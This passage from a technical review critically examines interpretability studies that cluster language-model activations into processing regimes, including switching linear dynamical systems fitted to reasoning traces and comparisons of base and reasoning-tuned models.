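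The steering test is stronger evidence. For each cluster, Cho and colleagues took the most central answer and picked the five or ten features with the largest attributions. They weakened or strengthened these features in the prompt and measured the logits of answers in the cluster. Across settings, the rank correlation between intervention strength and logit change was 0.20 to 0.35. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when they used a random answer from the cluster instead of the most central one, and close to zero for clusters based on meaning alone.

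Some positive effect is expected because the attributions estimate how scaling a feature changes the logits. The effect's transfer to other answers in the same cluster is more informative, and the near-zero result for meaning-based clusters suggests that this transfer is not automatic. But the score does not compare the cluster with other clusters for the same question, so an intervention that favoured several clusters equally would still count as a success.

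The results also varied between datasets. On MMLU questions, steering barely worked in Qwen3-8B, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08. It worked better in the smaller Qwen3-4B, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.52, but using a random member of the cluster worked as well as using the central answer. The evidence that these clusters are causally significant is therefore encouraging for one dataset and weak elsewhere.

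Attributions come closer to describing processing than activations do, because they estimate how much each feature contributes to the answer. But each feature here is tied to a position in one prompt, and the algorithm clusters each question separately, so a cluster for the singer question has no counterpart in a question about a river. To find a regime, which must recur across many inputs, an analyst would need to combine attributions across positions and then cluster answers to different questions together.

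### Cost and model size

| Study | What it clusters | Largest model | Reported computing needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doimo and colleagues | Activations | 70 billion parameters | Five A100 processors to extract activations from a 70-billion model |
| Michaud and colleagues | Gradients | 33 million parameters | A few hours on one A100 for 10,000 tokens, with a Pythia model of 19 million parameters excluding word tables |
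| *Towards Spectroscopy* | Susceptibilities | 1.4 billion parameters | 40 H200 processors for up to five days |
| Cho and colleagues | Meaning and attributions | 8 billion parameters | A backward pass for every batch of up to 128 answer tokens |

Activations take little extra computation because the model already computes them when it makes a prediction. A gradient has one number per weight, so storing 10,000 gradients at four bytes per number would take about 760 gigabytes for the small Pythia model and 320 terabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model. Susceptibility vectors are short, but estimating them requires evaluating the tokens under hundreds of slightly different sets of weights. Attribution avoids both problems but needs a transcoder for the model, and its backward passes take a lot of computation when prompts or answers are long.

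The computation these measures require matters most in a broad search over many kinds of text. With only a few hundred pairs of prompts, one containing a real name and the other an invented one, an analyst could compute several of the measures on the same predictions and compare how well each measure's clusters separate recalled answers from guesses.

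## Four regimes in the reasoning traces of eight models

Some regimes may be visible only in how processing changes from one step to the next, so clustering predictions one at a time would miss them. Carson and Reisizadeh looked for such regimes in reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer. They recorded an activation at the end of each sentence and fitted a switching linear dynamical system (SLDS), in which an unobserved state selects the linear rule for the next step. They report four regimes and interpret them as phases of reasoning.

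### From sentences to four clusters

Eight open models, from Gemma-2B to Llama-2-70B, answered questions from benchmarks such as GSM-8K (school mathematics) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts). This gave about 9,800 traces and 40,000 steps between sentences, or only about four steps per trace. Carson and Reisizadeh removed very short steps as jitter, then fitted a single linear rule to the rest, where $h_t$ is the activation after sentence t:

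$$h_{t+1}\approx Ah_t+c$$

The rule predicted about 51% of the variance in the next activation (R² ≈ 0.51). Some of that predictive power may have little to do with reasoning, because a trace's topic, such as fractions, stays the same from one sentence to the next. Suppose each trace had a fixed average activation and its sentences' activations varied randomly around it. If differences between traces made up a share f of the variance, the best linear rule would reach R² = f², so f ≈ 0.71 would be enough to produce 0.51.

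The residual is the part of the next activation that the rule fails to predict. Histograms of the residuals' lengths had several peaks, which Carson and Reisizadeh took as a sign of distinct regimes. They projected the residuals onto 40 directions and fitted Gaussian mixtures to the result. They report that the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a similar score with a smaller penalty, both suggested four components (K = 4).

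It is surprising that AIC and BIC both favored four clouds. At this sample size, a fifth cloud improves AIC if it raises the average log-likelihood by more than about 0.02 per point, while the threshold for BIC is 0.11. A fifth cloud must therefore have raised it by no more than about 0.02, yet Carson and Reisizadeh describe "rich multimodal structure" across the 40 directions. They don't give the scores for other values of K, and they also defend four regimes as a way to keep the model tractable.

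The way Carson and Reisizadeh assembled the data could also have produced the peaks. If activations differ in scale between the eight models, a pooled histogram of lengths can have several peaks even when each model has only one. Dropping short steps also removes the centre of the distribution of steps, which could leave a gap in a continuous cloud. A breakdown of the clusters by model and benchmark would help, but they don't report one. If each model mostly stayed in one cluster, the result would resemble the model stasis found in brain scans.

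### The switching model

Carson and Reisizadeh then fitted an SLDS with four regimes to the activations themselves:

$$h_{t+1}=h_t+V\big(M_{q_t}V^\top h_t+b_{q_t}\big)+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma_{q_t})$$

The regime $q_t$ switches as in a hidden Markov model. $V$ has one column for each of the 40 directions, so $V^\top h_t$ converts the activation into 40 coordinates. The matrix $M_{q_t}$ determines how the step depends on those coordinates, and the vector $b_{q_t}$ adds a constant term for each regime. Multiplying by $V$ maps the result back to the full activation space. Outside the 40 directions, the model predicts no change apart from noise. The noise $\varepsilon_t$ has a separate covariance in each regime, so two regimes could have the same matrix and vector and differ only in how much the steps scatter.

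The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each regime is at each step and refitting the four rules using those probabilities as weights.

### How well four regimes predict the next sentence

Carson and Reisizadeh give two figures for R² on held-out traces, 0.68 in the main text and 0.74 in their table of ablations, where they removed parts of the model one at a time:

| Model | Regimes | Held-out R² |
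|---|---|---|
| Full SLDS | 4 | 0.74 |
| Without the projection to 40 directions | 4 | 0.60 |
| One regime, with the projection | 1 | 0.58 |
| Original linear rule | 1 | 0.51 |
| Constant push in each regime, no dependence on position | 4 | 0.35 |

The one-regime model is a fairer baseline for the SLDS than the original linear rule used in the main text, because it uses the same projection as the SLDS. Against that baseline, switching adds 0.16 if the full model scores 0.74 and 0.10 if it scores 0.68. In the last row, four regimes that each have only an average step predict much worse than a single linear rule, so the activation's current position matters more than which of the four average steps comes next. The table has no results for two, three or eight regimes, so it doesn't show whether four works better than other numbers.

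The prediction method may also have inflated the score. The SLDS averages the predictions of its four rules, weighted by the probability of each regime. Carson and Reisizadeh define these probabilities using only the activations up to the current sentence, but say they computed them by forward-backward inference, which normally uses later activations too. If they did this on held-out traces, they inferred the regime partly from the activation being predicted. Such a leak could raise the score substantially. Even in a single Gaussian cloud with no groups, knowing which half a point falls in accounts for 2/π, or 64%, of the variance perpendicular to the cut.

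The transfer experiments test whether an SLDS fitted to one model and task also describes others. An SLDS fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM-8K reached an R² of 0.73 on the same model and task, 0.65 when only the task changed to StrategyQA, and 0.48 when only the model changed to Mistral-7B. Another, fitted to Mistral-7B on StrategyQA, fell from 0.71 on its own data to 0.30 on Phi-3-Medium with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

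According to the appendix, both fitting and evaluation used all available traces for each combination, so the 0.73 and 0.71 appear to come from the training data. If the 40,000 steps were spread evenly over the eight models and eight benchmarks the paper lists, each regime would have about 156 steps in each combination for fitting a rule with 40 inputs. Such a rule would explain about a quarter of the variance even in pure noise. The 0.65 on a new task is therefore better evidence, and it suggests that some of the dynamics carry over between tasks.

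Transfer between model families is harder to interpret. Llama-2-70B has 8,192 numbers in each activation and Mistral-7B has 4,096, so the analyst must match their coordinates before applying one model's rules to the other. Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they did this. They say the SLDS often beats a linear model without switching in these tests but give no figures, so the results do not establish that different models share the same regimes.

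### Extra clouds for a single group

People use mixture models either to find separate groups or to approximate an oddly shaped distribution by adding bell curves. Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020), in *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, point out that analysts choose the number of components with the same scores in both cases. A single group with a long right tail usually needs at least two Gaussian components, one of them just to cover the tail.

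Heavy tails on both sides have a similar effect. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails than a bell curve, is a blend of infinitely many bell curves with the same centre and different widths. A Gaussian mixture approximates it with a few bell curves. The components then separate small deviations from large ones, even though all the points belong to one group.

More data makes this worse, as Hennig warned. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (Cai, Campbell and Broderick, 2020) studies Bayesian mixtures, which assign a probability to each possible number of components. It proves that if the true distribution is not a finite mixture of components with the assumed shape, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily well, the probability of every fixed number falls to zero as the data grow. The fitted distribution converges to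 the true one, but a mixture with at most k components always stays some minimum distance away, so enough data rules out any given k.

Cai and colleagues also drew samples of 50 to 10,000 points from a single Laplace distribution. The estimated number of Gaussian components kept rising with sample size, whereas for data from a single Gaussian it settled at one. In another experiment, replacing 1% of the points from a two-component Gaussian mixture with Laplace data made the estimate grow. The theorem does not cover BIC directly, but BIC approximates the same kind of Bayesian comparison in large samples.

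Groups can be hard to identify even when we know they exist. *Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2015) gives the example of electrical recordings from several neurons, where there is a true number of components but their shape is usually far from clear.

Models that switch between states over time have the same weakness. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated animal movements with exactly two states and used BIC to select a number from two to five. When the fitted model was correct, BIC selected two in all 100 datasets. It selected three in all 100 when one state's distribution had a heavier tail than the model allowed, and in all 100 when one state's durations did not follow the pattern a Markov chain implies. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) also says that AIC and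 BIC tend to select extra states, which compensate for structure missing from the model.

One simulation by Pohle and colleagues resembles pooling eight language models. It combined ten animals whose typical step length in the active state differed by about 15%. BIC still selected two states in 79 of the 100 datasets, but AIC did so in only 3. Language models probably differ from one another by much more.

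Carson and Reisizadeh show that neither a Gaussian nor a Laplace distribution fits the lengths of their residuals, and conclude that describing the data requires several regimes. But a single distribution with another shape, such as a skewed one, could still fit. They also show that the four clusters separate residuals partly by length, which would also happen if a mixture model were fitted to a single heavy-tailed distribution. The cluster centres differ in their plots, so heavy tails alone probably cannot explain the result, but skew could also separate the centres.

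### Several lines for one curve

An SLDS can also need several rules because the true rule is curved. Suppose a position x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the next step is always x². Nothing switches. The best single line is flat and explains none of the variance in the steps. If an analyst cuts the range into K equal pieces and fits a line to each, the lines together explain

$$1-\frac{1}{K^4}$$

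which is 93.75% for two pieces and 99.6% for four. The large gain from extra lines would look like strong evidence for regimes.

A curved relationship can also produce several peaks in the residuals from a linear fit. If the next step is x³, the best single line is 0.6x, and the residuals x³ − 0.6x bunch together near their turning points at −0.18 and 0.18. With little noise, their histogram has two peaks, and a Gaussian mixture fitted to them would probably have at least two components. Such peaks are therefore weak evidence of a hidden switch.

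The physical analogy that Carson and Reisizadeh use has exactly this form. They compare regimes to two valleys in which a particle can settle, with the energy at position x given by

$$U(x)=\frac a4x^4-\frac b2x^2$$

The particle stays in one valley until random jolts carry it over the barrier, but the same force law, bx − ax³, applies everywhere. One could reasonably call its two recurring patterns of behaviour regimes, even though no hidden state changes the rule. Linderman and colleagues fitted a recurrent SLDS to a similar system, the Lorenz system, three smooth equations whose solution circles in one of two planes and occasionally crosses to the other. Their model assigned one state to each plane. They present such models as a tractable approximation to nonlinear systems, which is a weaker claim than saying that the system itself switches rules.

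An analyst can distinguish the two cases by checking whether the current activation determines the regime. If it does, the regimes may only be parts of one nonlinear rule. If the same activation leads to different steps depending on the regime, the regime contains information that the activation lacks. This test needs enough traces that pass through similar activations, and such traces are rare in 40 dimensions.

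Another option is to let the rules blend. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, replace sharp switches with gradual transitions whose width the model learns from the data. They simulated a system that changes smoothly from clockwise rotation on one side to anticlockwise rotation on the other. Their model recovered this motion, but a recurrent SLDS jumped back and forth between its two rules near the boundary, so some of the switches it inferred were artifacts. The smooth version would be difficult to apply to reasoning traces, because the memory it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes it hard to use with more than three.

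### Three regimes of belief

Carson and Reisizadeh's second study has a measure outside the clustering against which to check the regimes. They asked Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT about twelve misinformation themes, such as false claims about vaccines, and inserted misleading prompts at chosen points in some of the traces. There were about 3,000 traces of roughly 50 sentences each. After every sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and calculated a belief score:

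$$\frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True})+P(\text{False})}$$

Most scores were close to 0 or 1. The main text gives this pattern as the reason for using three regimes: factual (below 0.2), transitional, and accepting the misinformation (above 0.8). The appendix instead says that the number of regimes, K = 3, was chosen using BIC.

Scores can cluster at both ends without separate regimes. The score is a logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-d})$, of the difference d between the model's logits for "True" and "False". If d followed a single bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 4, 73% of the scores would fall below 0.2 or above 0.8.

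For Llama-2-70B, the SLDS predicted the next activation with an R² of 0.72 and predicted whether the model would end up accepting the claim with 88% accuracy. The baselines included a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network for sequences that can learn nonlinear rules and has no discrete regimes. In the paper's text, the R² is 0.57 to 0.58 for the GRU and about 0.45 for the linear model, but in the table it is 0.48 and 0.35. The SLDS has a higher R² than both baselines on either set of figures, which is the best evidence in the paper against the smooth-curve objection. But a single small GRU may be a weak baseline, and the comparison would be unfair if the SLDS used later activations to infer its regimes.

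The fitted model became much more likely to enter the misinformation regime after a misleading prompt. This supports a link between the regime and the language model's answers, but the prompt also adds text, which would change the activations even if the language model processed text the same way. Simulated traces reproduced the timing and size of the shifts in belief. Some of that match is expected by design, because the simulations pushed the activation by an amount estimated from the real misleading prompts.

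### Where the names come from

The four regimes in the main study have no measure comparable to the belief score. Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes represent phases "such as systematic decomposition, answer synthesis, exploratory variance, or even failure loops". They don't say which cluster corresponds to which phase, show sentences from each cluster, or report that anyone labelled the text. Later in the paper, they give the examples as systematic decomposition, stable reasoning and "error correction loops". The names are best read as hypotheses, since a loop that corrects errors is nearly the opposite of one that fails.

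Linderman and colleagues also named their own states when they applied a recurrent model to the movements of five basketball players. They hand-picked five of the 30 states, but plotted where on the court each occurred and how often each player used it, so readers could check the names. One state was a drive towards the hoop, which LeBron James used most. A similar check for reasoning traces would be to print random sentences from each regime and have people sort them without seeing the clusters.

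Some of the named regimes could also have simpler explanations. About a quarter of the 40,000 steps are the last in their trace, so a cluster that looks like "answer synthesis" might contain only final steps. The final-layer activation also directly determines the next token, so clusters could reflect how the next sentence begins. An analyst could test the "failure loops" label by checking whether sentences in that regime repeat earlier ones and whether traces that enter it end in wrong answers more often. The average trace has only about four steps, which leaves little room for a loop to repeat. Longer traces would also make it easier to measure whether regimes last, a question that *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* later examined in base and reasoning models.

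## Persistent regimes in models trained to reason

The traces Carson and Reisizadeh studied averaged only about four steps, too few to show whether regimes last. Models trained to reason write much longer traces. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues fitted a switching model to traces from four reasoning models and their base models.

The pairs have 1.5, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Three of the reasoning models are distilled, meaning they learned by imitating traces from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fourth is QwQ-32B. All the models answered mathematics questions from GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH-500, and questions on many subjects from MMLU-Pro. The researchers recorded one activation per sentence, at its last token.

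### An encoder that keeps neighbouring sentences together

Where Carson and Reisizadeh used PCA to reduce their activations, Harrasse and colleagues used CEBRA, a neural network that Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, developed for brain recordings. It converts each activation into a short vector z, called an embedding. Training compares each sentence with one "positive" example, which should end up close to it, and several "negative" examples, which should end up far away. Here the positive was an adjacent sentence in the same trace. The negatives were distant sentences in that trace and sentences about other problems. The encoder minimises

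$$\mathcal L=-\log\frac{e^{z_t\cdot z_+/\tau}}{e^{z_t\cdot z_+/\tau}+\sum_- e^{z_t\cdot z_-/\tau}}$$

Every z has length one, so the products are cosine similarities, and τ sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The fraction is the probability of picking the true neighbour from the set of candidates.

An encoder can succeed at this by representing anything that changes slowly along a trace, such as the topic or the distance from the start. Schneider and colleagues tested CEBRA on recordings from rats running along a track. Using only the order of the recordings, and without receiving the animal's position, it produced a ring that matched that position. The ring is a continuum, which a switching model would cut into arcs.

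The encoder can also distort regimes that do exist. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, prove that contrastive training without a model of the dynamics cannot in general recover how a system moves. They simulated data with real switches, trained an encoder similar to CEBRA, and fitted switching rules afterwards, as Harrasse and colleagues did. This captured 85% of the variance in the true dynamics, compared with 99.9% when they trained the encoder and the rules together. Even the joint method needed at least 100 points per sequence, and it identified the active rule less accurately once the chance of a switch reached 10 to 20% per step, which is about how often switches occur in the reasoning traces.

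### Four measures of switching

The switching model is a switching linear dynamical system, as in the previous section, but it applies directly to the embeddings. The researchers fitted its linear rules and its table of transition probabilities, T, by expectation-maximisation, an alternating procedure like the one Carson and Reisizadeh used, and chose the number of regimes, K, by BIC.

Harrasse and colleagues summarise each fit with four numbers. Persistence is the share of steps on which the regime stays the same. The other three are

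$$K_{\text{eff}}=e^{-\sum_k\pi_k\ln\pi_k},\qquad \mathrm{TVD}=\frac1K\sum_i\frac12\sum_j\left|T_{ij}-\frac1K\right|,\qquad \text{gap}=1-|\lambda_2|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of sentences in regime k. The effective number of states, $K_{\text{eff}}$, is 5 if the model uses five regimes equally and lower if some are rare. Transition structure, or TVD, measures how far the transition table is from choosing every next regime with equal probability. The spectral gap uses the table's second-largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_2$, and is small when the system takes a long time to forget which regime it started in.

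| Pair (base → reasoning) | Effective states | Persistence | Transition structure | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen and QwQ, 32 billion | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

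Despite the paper's title, persistence hardly changed in two of the four model pairs. Transition structure changed more consistently, rising in all 16 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The figures for the three smaller pairs come from final layers, where activations mostly reflect the next token, according to the paper, but averages that include middle layers look similar.

Transition structure, measured by TVD, adds little to persistence and the effective number of states. If a regime continues with probability p and no other regime follows it with a probability above 1/K, it contributes p − 1/K to TVD. Putting the table's values for the other two measures into this formula reproduces all eight TVD values to within 0.02. In the 14-billion-parameter pair, TVD rose although persistence fell slightly, because the reasoning model used more regimes.

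TVD also reveals little about the order of regimes. With K = 5 and p = 0.8, it equals 0.6 whether a regime is always followed by the same other regime or by a random one. The paper's description of its main finding as "more differentiated transition structure" therefore suggests more than TVD shows. The spectral gap is more informative. For the Llama reasoning model, it would be about 0.23 if every switch went to a random regime, but it was 0.10, so the model must stay in some regimes or groups of regimes for longer than average. The same is true of the Llama base model, where the gap was 0.20 and random switching would give 0.38.

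The larger number of regimes may come from more data, because longer traces contain more sentences and BIC tends to give a larger K for larger datasets.

Too many regimes can in turn make persistence meaningless. Harrasse and colleagues prove that if K exceeds the true number, one can split a regime into interchangeable copies without changing the fit at all. Persistence then falls by

$$\pi_r T_{rr}(1-\delta)$$

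where $\pi_r$ is the share of time in the original regime, $T_{rr}$ is its chance of continuing, and δ is the chance of staying in the same copy when it does. For a regime that takes up half the sentences and continues 90% of the time, two equal copies chosen at random would lower persistence by 0.225. Comparisons of persistence are therefore safer when both models have the same K. With K fixed at five, persistence was higher in the reasoning model in all 12 settings for the three smaller pairs, averaging 0.81 against 0.66.

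Harrasse and colleagues repeated their fits with several random seeds, and most of the summary numbers varied moderately. The spectral gap of the smallest base model on MMLU-Pro was among the least stable, at 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.19. They did not test whether different seeds assign the same sentences to the same regimes. Alonso and Vidaurre found that repeated fits to brain scans often gave considerably different timings, and two such fits could still have the same average persistence.

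### What the controls exclude

Reasoning models answer more questions correctly, which could have explained why they stay in a regime longer. To check this, Harrasse and colleagues kept only the GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved, 1,065 for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and 1,116 for the 14-billion-parameter pair. With K = 5, the average stay in a regime still rose from 2.18 to 4.73 sentences in the smaller pair and from 2.86 to 8.65 in the larger, so correctness cannot explain the whole difference.

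The encoder might also have created the persistence by pulling adjacent sentences together. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by retraining it with positives drawn from non-adjacent sentences in the same trace. Average persistence fell from 0.66 to 0.58 in the base models but only from 0.81 to 0.79 in the reasoning models, which still had higher persistence in all 12 settings. This is good evidence that adjacency in training did not produce the difference. However, the encoder still learned to group sentences from the same trace, so it could be grouping them by topic.

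PCA, which uses no pairs, gave the same qualitative difference between base and reasoning models, but it split the traces into many regimes, which were much shorter. How long a regime seems to last therefore depends considerably on the encoder.

The test of the persistence prior rules out a weaker alternative explanation, that the prior made the regimes persist. A prior is an assumption that the fitting procedure combines with the data, and this one was meant to favour staying in the same regime. Removing it or making it five times stronger changed the effective number of states by at most 0.10 and the other reported measures by less than 0.01. But the formula in the paper adds the same constant to every transition count, including switches between regimes, so if the prior had any effect, it would slightly reduce persistence.

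Shuffling the sentences within each trace tests whether their order matters, because it keeps every embedding and changes only the sequence. After shuffling, the average stay in a regime fell from 7.98 to 3.04 sentences for the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K. In all 12 settings, the reasoning model's advantage over its base model shrank or reversed. The switching model also began to predict worse than a single linear rule. Static differences between sentences therefore cannot explain the full result, but shuffling would also remove a smooth drift through a continuum.

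In one base model, Llama, shuffling the sentences in each MATH-500 trace reduced the average stay in a regime only from 3.91 to 3.71 sentences. Long stays survive shuffling when most of a trace's sentences belong to one regime, so these regimes may mainly distinguish one problem from another, as in the model stasis found in brain scans.

To see whether the regimes carry over between datasets, Harrasse and colleagues trained the encoder on GSM8K, froze it, and fitted separate four-regime models to the other benchmarks. After they matched the regimes, the transition tables for GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro had similarities of at least 0.85 out of 1. MATH-500 matched less well. However, two tables can score this high even when their regimes switch in different patterns. If every regime in both tables has an 80% chance of continuing at each step, the tables score 0.88 even if each regime in one table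 always switches to the same next regime and those in the other switch at random.

The regimes' centres also matched, with cosine similarities of at least 0.76, but only after a rotation chosen to align them. A rotation can perfectly align any two sets of four mutually perpendicular centres, whatever they represent, and a shared encoder should make the rotation unnecessary. More convincingly, rules fitted to one of these three benchmarks predicted the others better than a single linear rule did.

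None of the controls matches traces by length, and longer traces alone can raise persistence. Suppose every trace passes through five stages of equal length. A trace of 15 sentences then has four switches in 14 steps, which gives a persistence of 0.71 and stays of 3 sentences. A trace of 41 sentences has four switches in 40 steps, which gives 0.90 and 8.2 sentences. These lengths are invented, but the results are close to those for the 14-billion-parameter pair on problems that both models solved, where persistence rose from 0.71 to 0.90 and the average stay from 2.86 to 8.65 sentences.

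I think length is the most serious remaining alternative explanation. Reasoning training makes traces longer, and longer stages would produce most of the reported pattern. Longer stages would be a real change in the model's behaviour, but they would be visible in the text without examining its internals. A fairer test would compare base and reasoning traces with the same number of sentences.

### Training and the explanation from rewards

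Harrasse and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning encourages persistence. A model rewarded for a correct final answer gains from following one coherent strategy over many sentences, whereas training to predict the next token provides no such incentive. They prove that if continuing with the current strategy is usually worth more than switching, a model that tends to choose the more valuable option will usually continue.

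The experiments are a poor test of this explanation because the three distilled models learned by predicting tokens in another model's traces. Harrasse and colleagues also trained their own Llama model on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and examined it during training. In the first quarter of training, the effective number of states rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500, but persistence fell over the run. The researchers suggest that longer or fuller training might be needed to raise persistence, but this experiment shows that a model can acquire more regimes from reasoning traces without staying in them longer.

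### Regimes and stages of reasoning

To find out what the regimes correspond to, the researchers had another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, label each GSM8K sentence with a stage such as planning, calculating or checking. In the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences expressing uncertainty and 68% of those checking earlier work. In the 14-billion-parameter model, these two kinds of sentences were divided between two regimes. Both models, and the Llama model, had a regime that contained most final answers, while planning and setting up the problem were spread across more regimes.

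This is much better support for the names than Carson and Reisizadeh offered for their four phases. But the percentages need a baseline, since a regime containing half of all sentences would contain about half of each stage by chance. The labels also come from the text. A sentence beginning with "Wait" is easy to label as uncertain, and its activation may differ because of its wording. To separate wording from processing, one could rewrite the uncertain sentences in a confident tone, or add "Wait" to ordinary calculations, and see whether the regime changes.

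### Swapping labels and transplanting dynamics

In the first causal test, Harrasse and colleagues kept the fitted rules but randomly shuffled them among the regimes. Predictions got much worse for every model and dataset, especially in later layers. They take this to mean that the regimes are distinct modes of processing.

Swapping labels also worsens predictions for the curve from the previous section, where the next step is always x². Exchanging the straight lines fitted to its two halves lowers R² to about −14, although nothing in the system switches. A drop in R² after swapping therefore shows only that the partition was useful for prediction. Swapping labels is not a causal test of the language model, because it changes only the analyst's model.

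Transplantation intervenes on the language model's activations without changing its weights. Every 20 tokens, the method encodes the base model's activation with the reasoning model's encoder and finds the regime with the nearest centre. It looks up the regime most likely to come next in the reasoning model and calculates how the predicted embedding would change if that regime were almost certain. It then converts this change into a direction in activation space and shifts the base model's activation in that direction.

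This test used problems that a base model had failed in all eight attempts. With the pushes, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 60% of its GSM8K problems, 24% of its MATH-500 problems and 22% of its SVAMP problems at least once in eight new attempts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 46% on GSM8K, 33% on MATH-500 and 28% on MMLU-Pro. The sets contained 27 to 50 problems each.

The paper compares these figures with zero, the base model's score on the attempts used to select the problems. New unsteered attempts would probably have solved some of these problems. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, it has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row and a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in the next eight. Without new unsteered attempts, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from steering.

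A push of the same size in a random direction would be another important control. The intervention acts at the final layer, so it can affect later text only by changing which token is chosen next. A random push could sometimes help by breaking the model out of a repeated mistake. Because regimes usually persist, the most likely next regime is usually the current one, so the method mostly reinforces it. An improvement would therefore be weak evidence that switches between regimes matter.

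Harrasse and colleagues also used the rules fitted to each model to predict the traces of its partner. On average, R² fell by 25.1% for reasoning traces predicted with the base model's rules, and by 17.4% for base traces predicted with the reasoning model's rules. They interpret the difference as evidence that training reorganises dynamics already present in the base model. However, both losses average about 0.10 in absolute terms. The percentages differ because R² was already lower for the reasoning models.

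Switching also improved R² less in the reasoning models. On GSM8K and MATH-500, its average gain over a single linear rule was 0.048, compared with 0.080 in the base models, and the gain was smaller in all six pairings of model and benchmark. This is some evidence against the claim that reasoning training makes regimes more important.

There is better evidence that reasoning training reuses representations a base model already has. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in the activations of base Llama-3.1-8B that made its distilled reasoning version backtrack, or reconsider earlier steps, but did not make the base model do so. This finding covers one behaviour and does not depend on dividing the trace into regimes.

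### Pruning unpromising traces

If some regimes often lead to wrong answers, a system could abandon traces that spend too long in them. Harrasse and colleagues built a method called PrefixGuard on this idea. It starts four answers and stops each at a quarter of the token budget. It scores them partly by their regimes and transitions, finishes the highest-scoring one, generates some more answers, and uses another score to choose the final answer. The comparison method, self-consistency, generates several answers and picks the most common.

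PrefixGuard was more accurate in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average. The largest gain, 12.5 points, came from a set of only 21 problems. Weighting each setting by its number of problems lowers the average gain to about 3.7 points, or roughly 16 of 444 problems. The gain is small but probably real, because a method with no advantage would win at least 11 of 12 independent comparisons only about 0.3% of the time.

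It is less clear that the regimes are responsible for PrefixGuard's results. PrefixGuard learns which regimes are associated with failure from answers labeled correct or incorrect, whereas self-consistency uses no such labels. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that activations can be used to predict whether an answer will be correct before the model finishes writing its reasoning. A probe trained on the raw activations with the same labels would therefore be a fairer comparison. If it worked equally well, the regimes would be unnecessary for pruning.

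### Other evidence from reasoning traces

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) made the closest independent comparison in *Topology of Reasoning*. They averaged the activations in each line of a trace, sorted the averages into 200 clusters with k-means, and followed the path from cluster to cluster. The path of the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model returned to earlier clusters more often than that of its base model and covered a wider range of clusters. Some clusters contained additions or multiplications, and one contained sentences beginning with "Wait".

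Length is a problem here too, because longer traces are more likely to return to a cluster by chance. If each line fell into one of the 200 clusters at random, a 10-line trace would have about a 16% chance of returning to a cluster after leaving it, and a 50-line trace would have more than a 99% chance. Minegishi and colleagues also found that the 14-billion-parameter model returned to earlier clusters in every trace on a hard mathematics test, more often than the more accurate 32-billion-parameter model. They attribute this to the smaller model switching back and forth between languages, so a return to a cluster need not mean that a model is reconsidering its answer.

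Other work starts from similar clusters. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups steps by the pattern of similarities among their tokens and reports clear separation in a two-dimensional plot coloured by cluster. However, a continuum divided into coloured segments can look much the same. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) uses these clusters as states in a further analysis but does not test whether they are separate.

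Harrasse and colleagues limit their claims to mathematical, symbolic and multi-step problems with written reasoning. They make no claim about tool use, long-term planning or reasoning without visible steps, and they describe the switching model as an approximation. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) has begun to study models that reason in their activations without writing the steps down. With these models, an analyst could remove differences in length by using the same number of internal steps for every problem, but would still have to find out what each step does.

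## Overlapping components from sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis

Switching models assign each sentence of a reasoning trace to exactly one regime, but a language model can do two things in one sentence. For example, "Lindgren was born in 1907, and 1907 plus 38 is 1945, so that's right" recalls a birth year and checks a sum. Suppose recall moves an activation one unit in one direction, and checking a sum moves it one unit in a perpendicular direction. Sentences that only recall lie at (1, 0), sentences that only check lie at (0, 1), and this sentence lies at (1, 1), one unit from both. K-means with those two centres has to break the tie arbitrarily, so its label omits either the recall or the check.

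A third cluster at (1, 1) avoids the tie, but its label doesn't show what the sentence has in common with the other two groups. Ten behaviours that combine freely would also need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 exclusive clusters, one for each combination, but only ten components if several can be active at once.

### Dictionaries with 5 to 50 components

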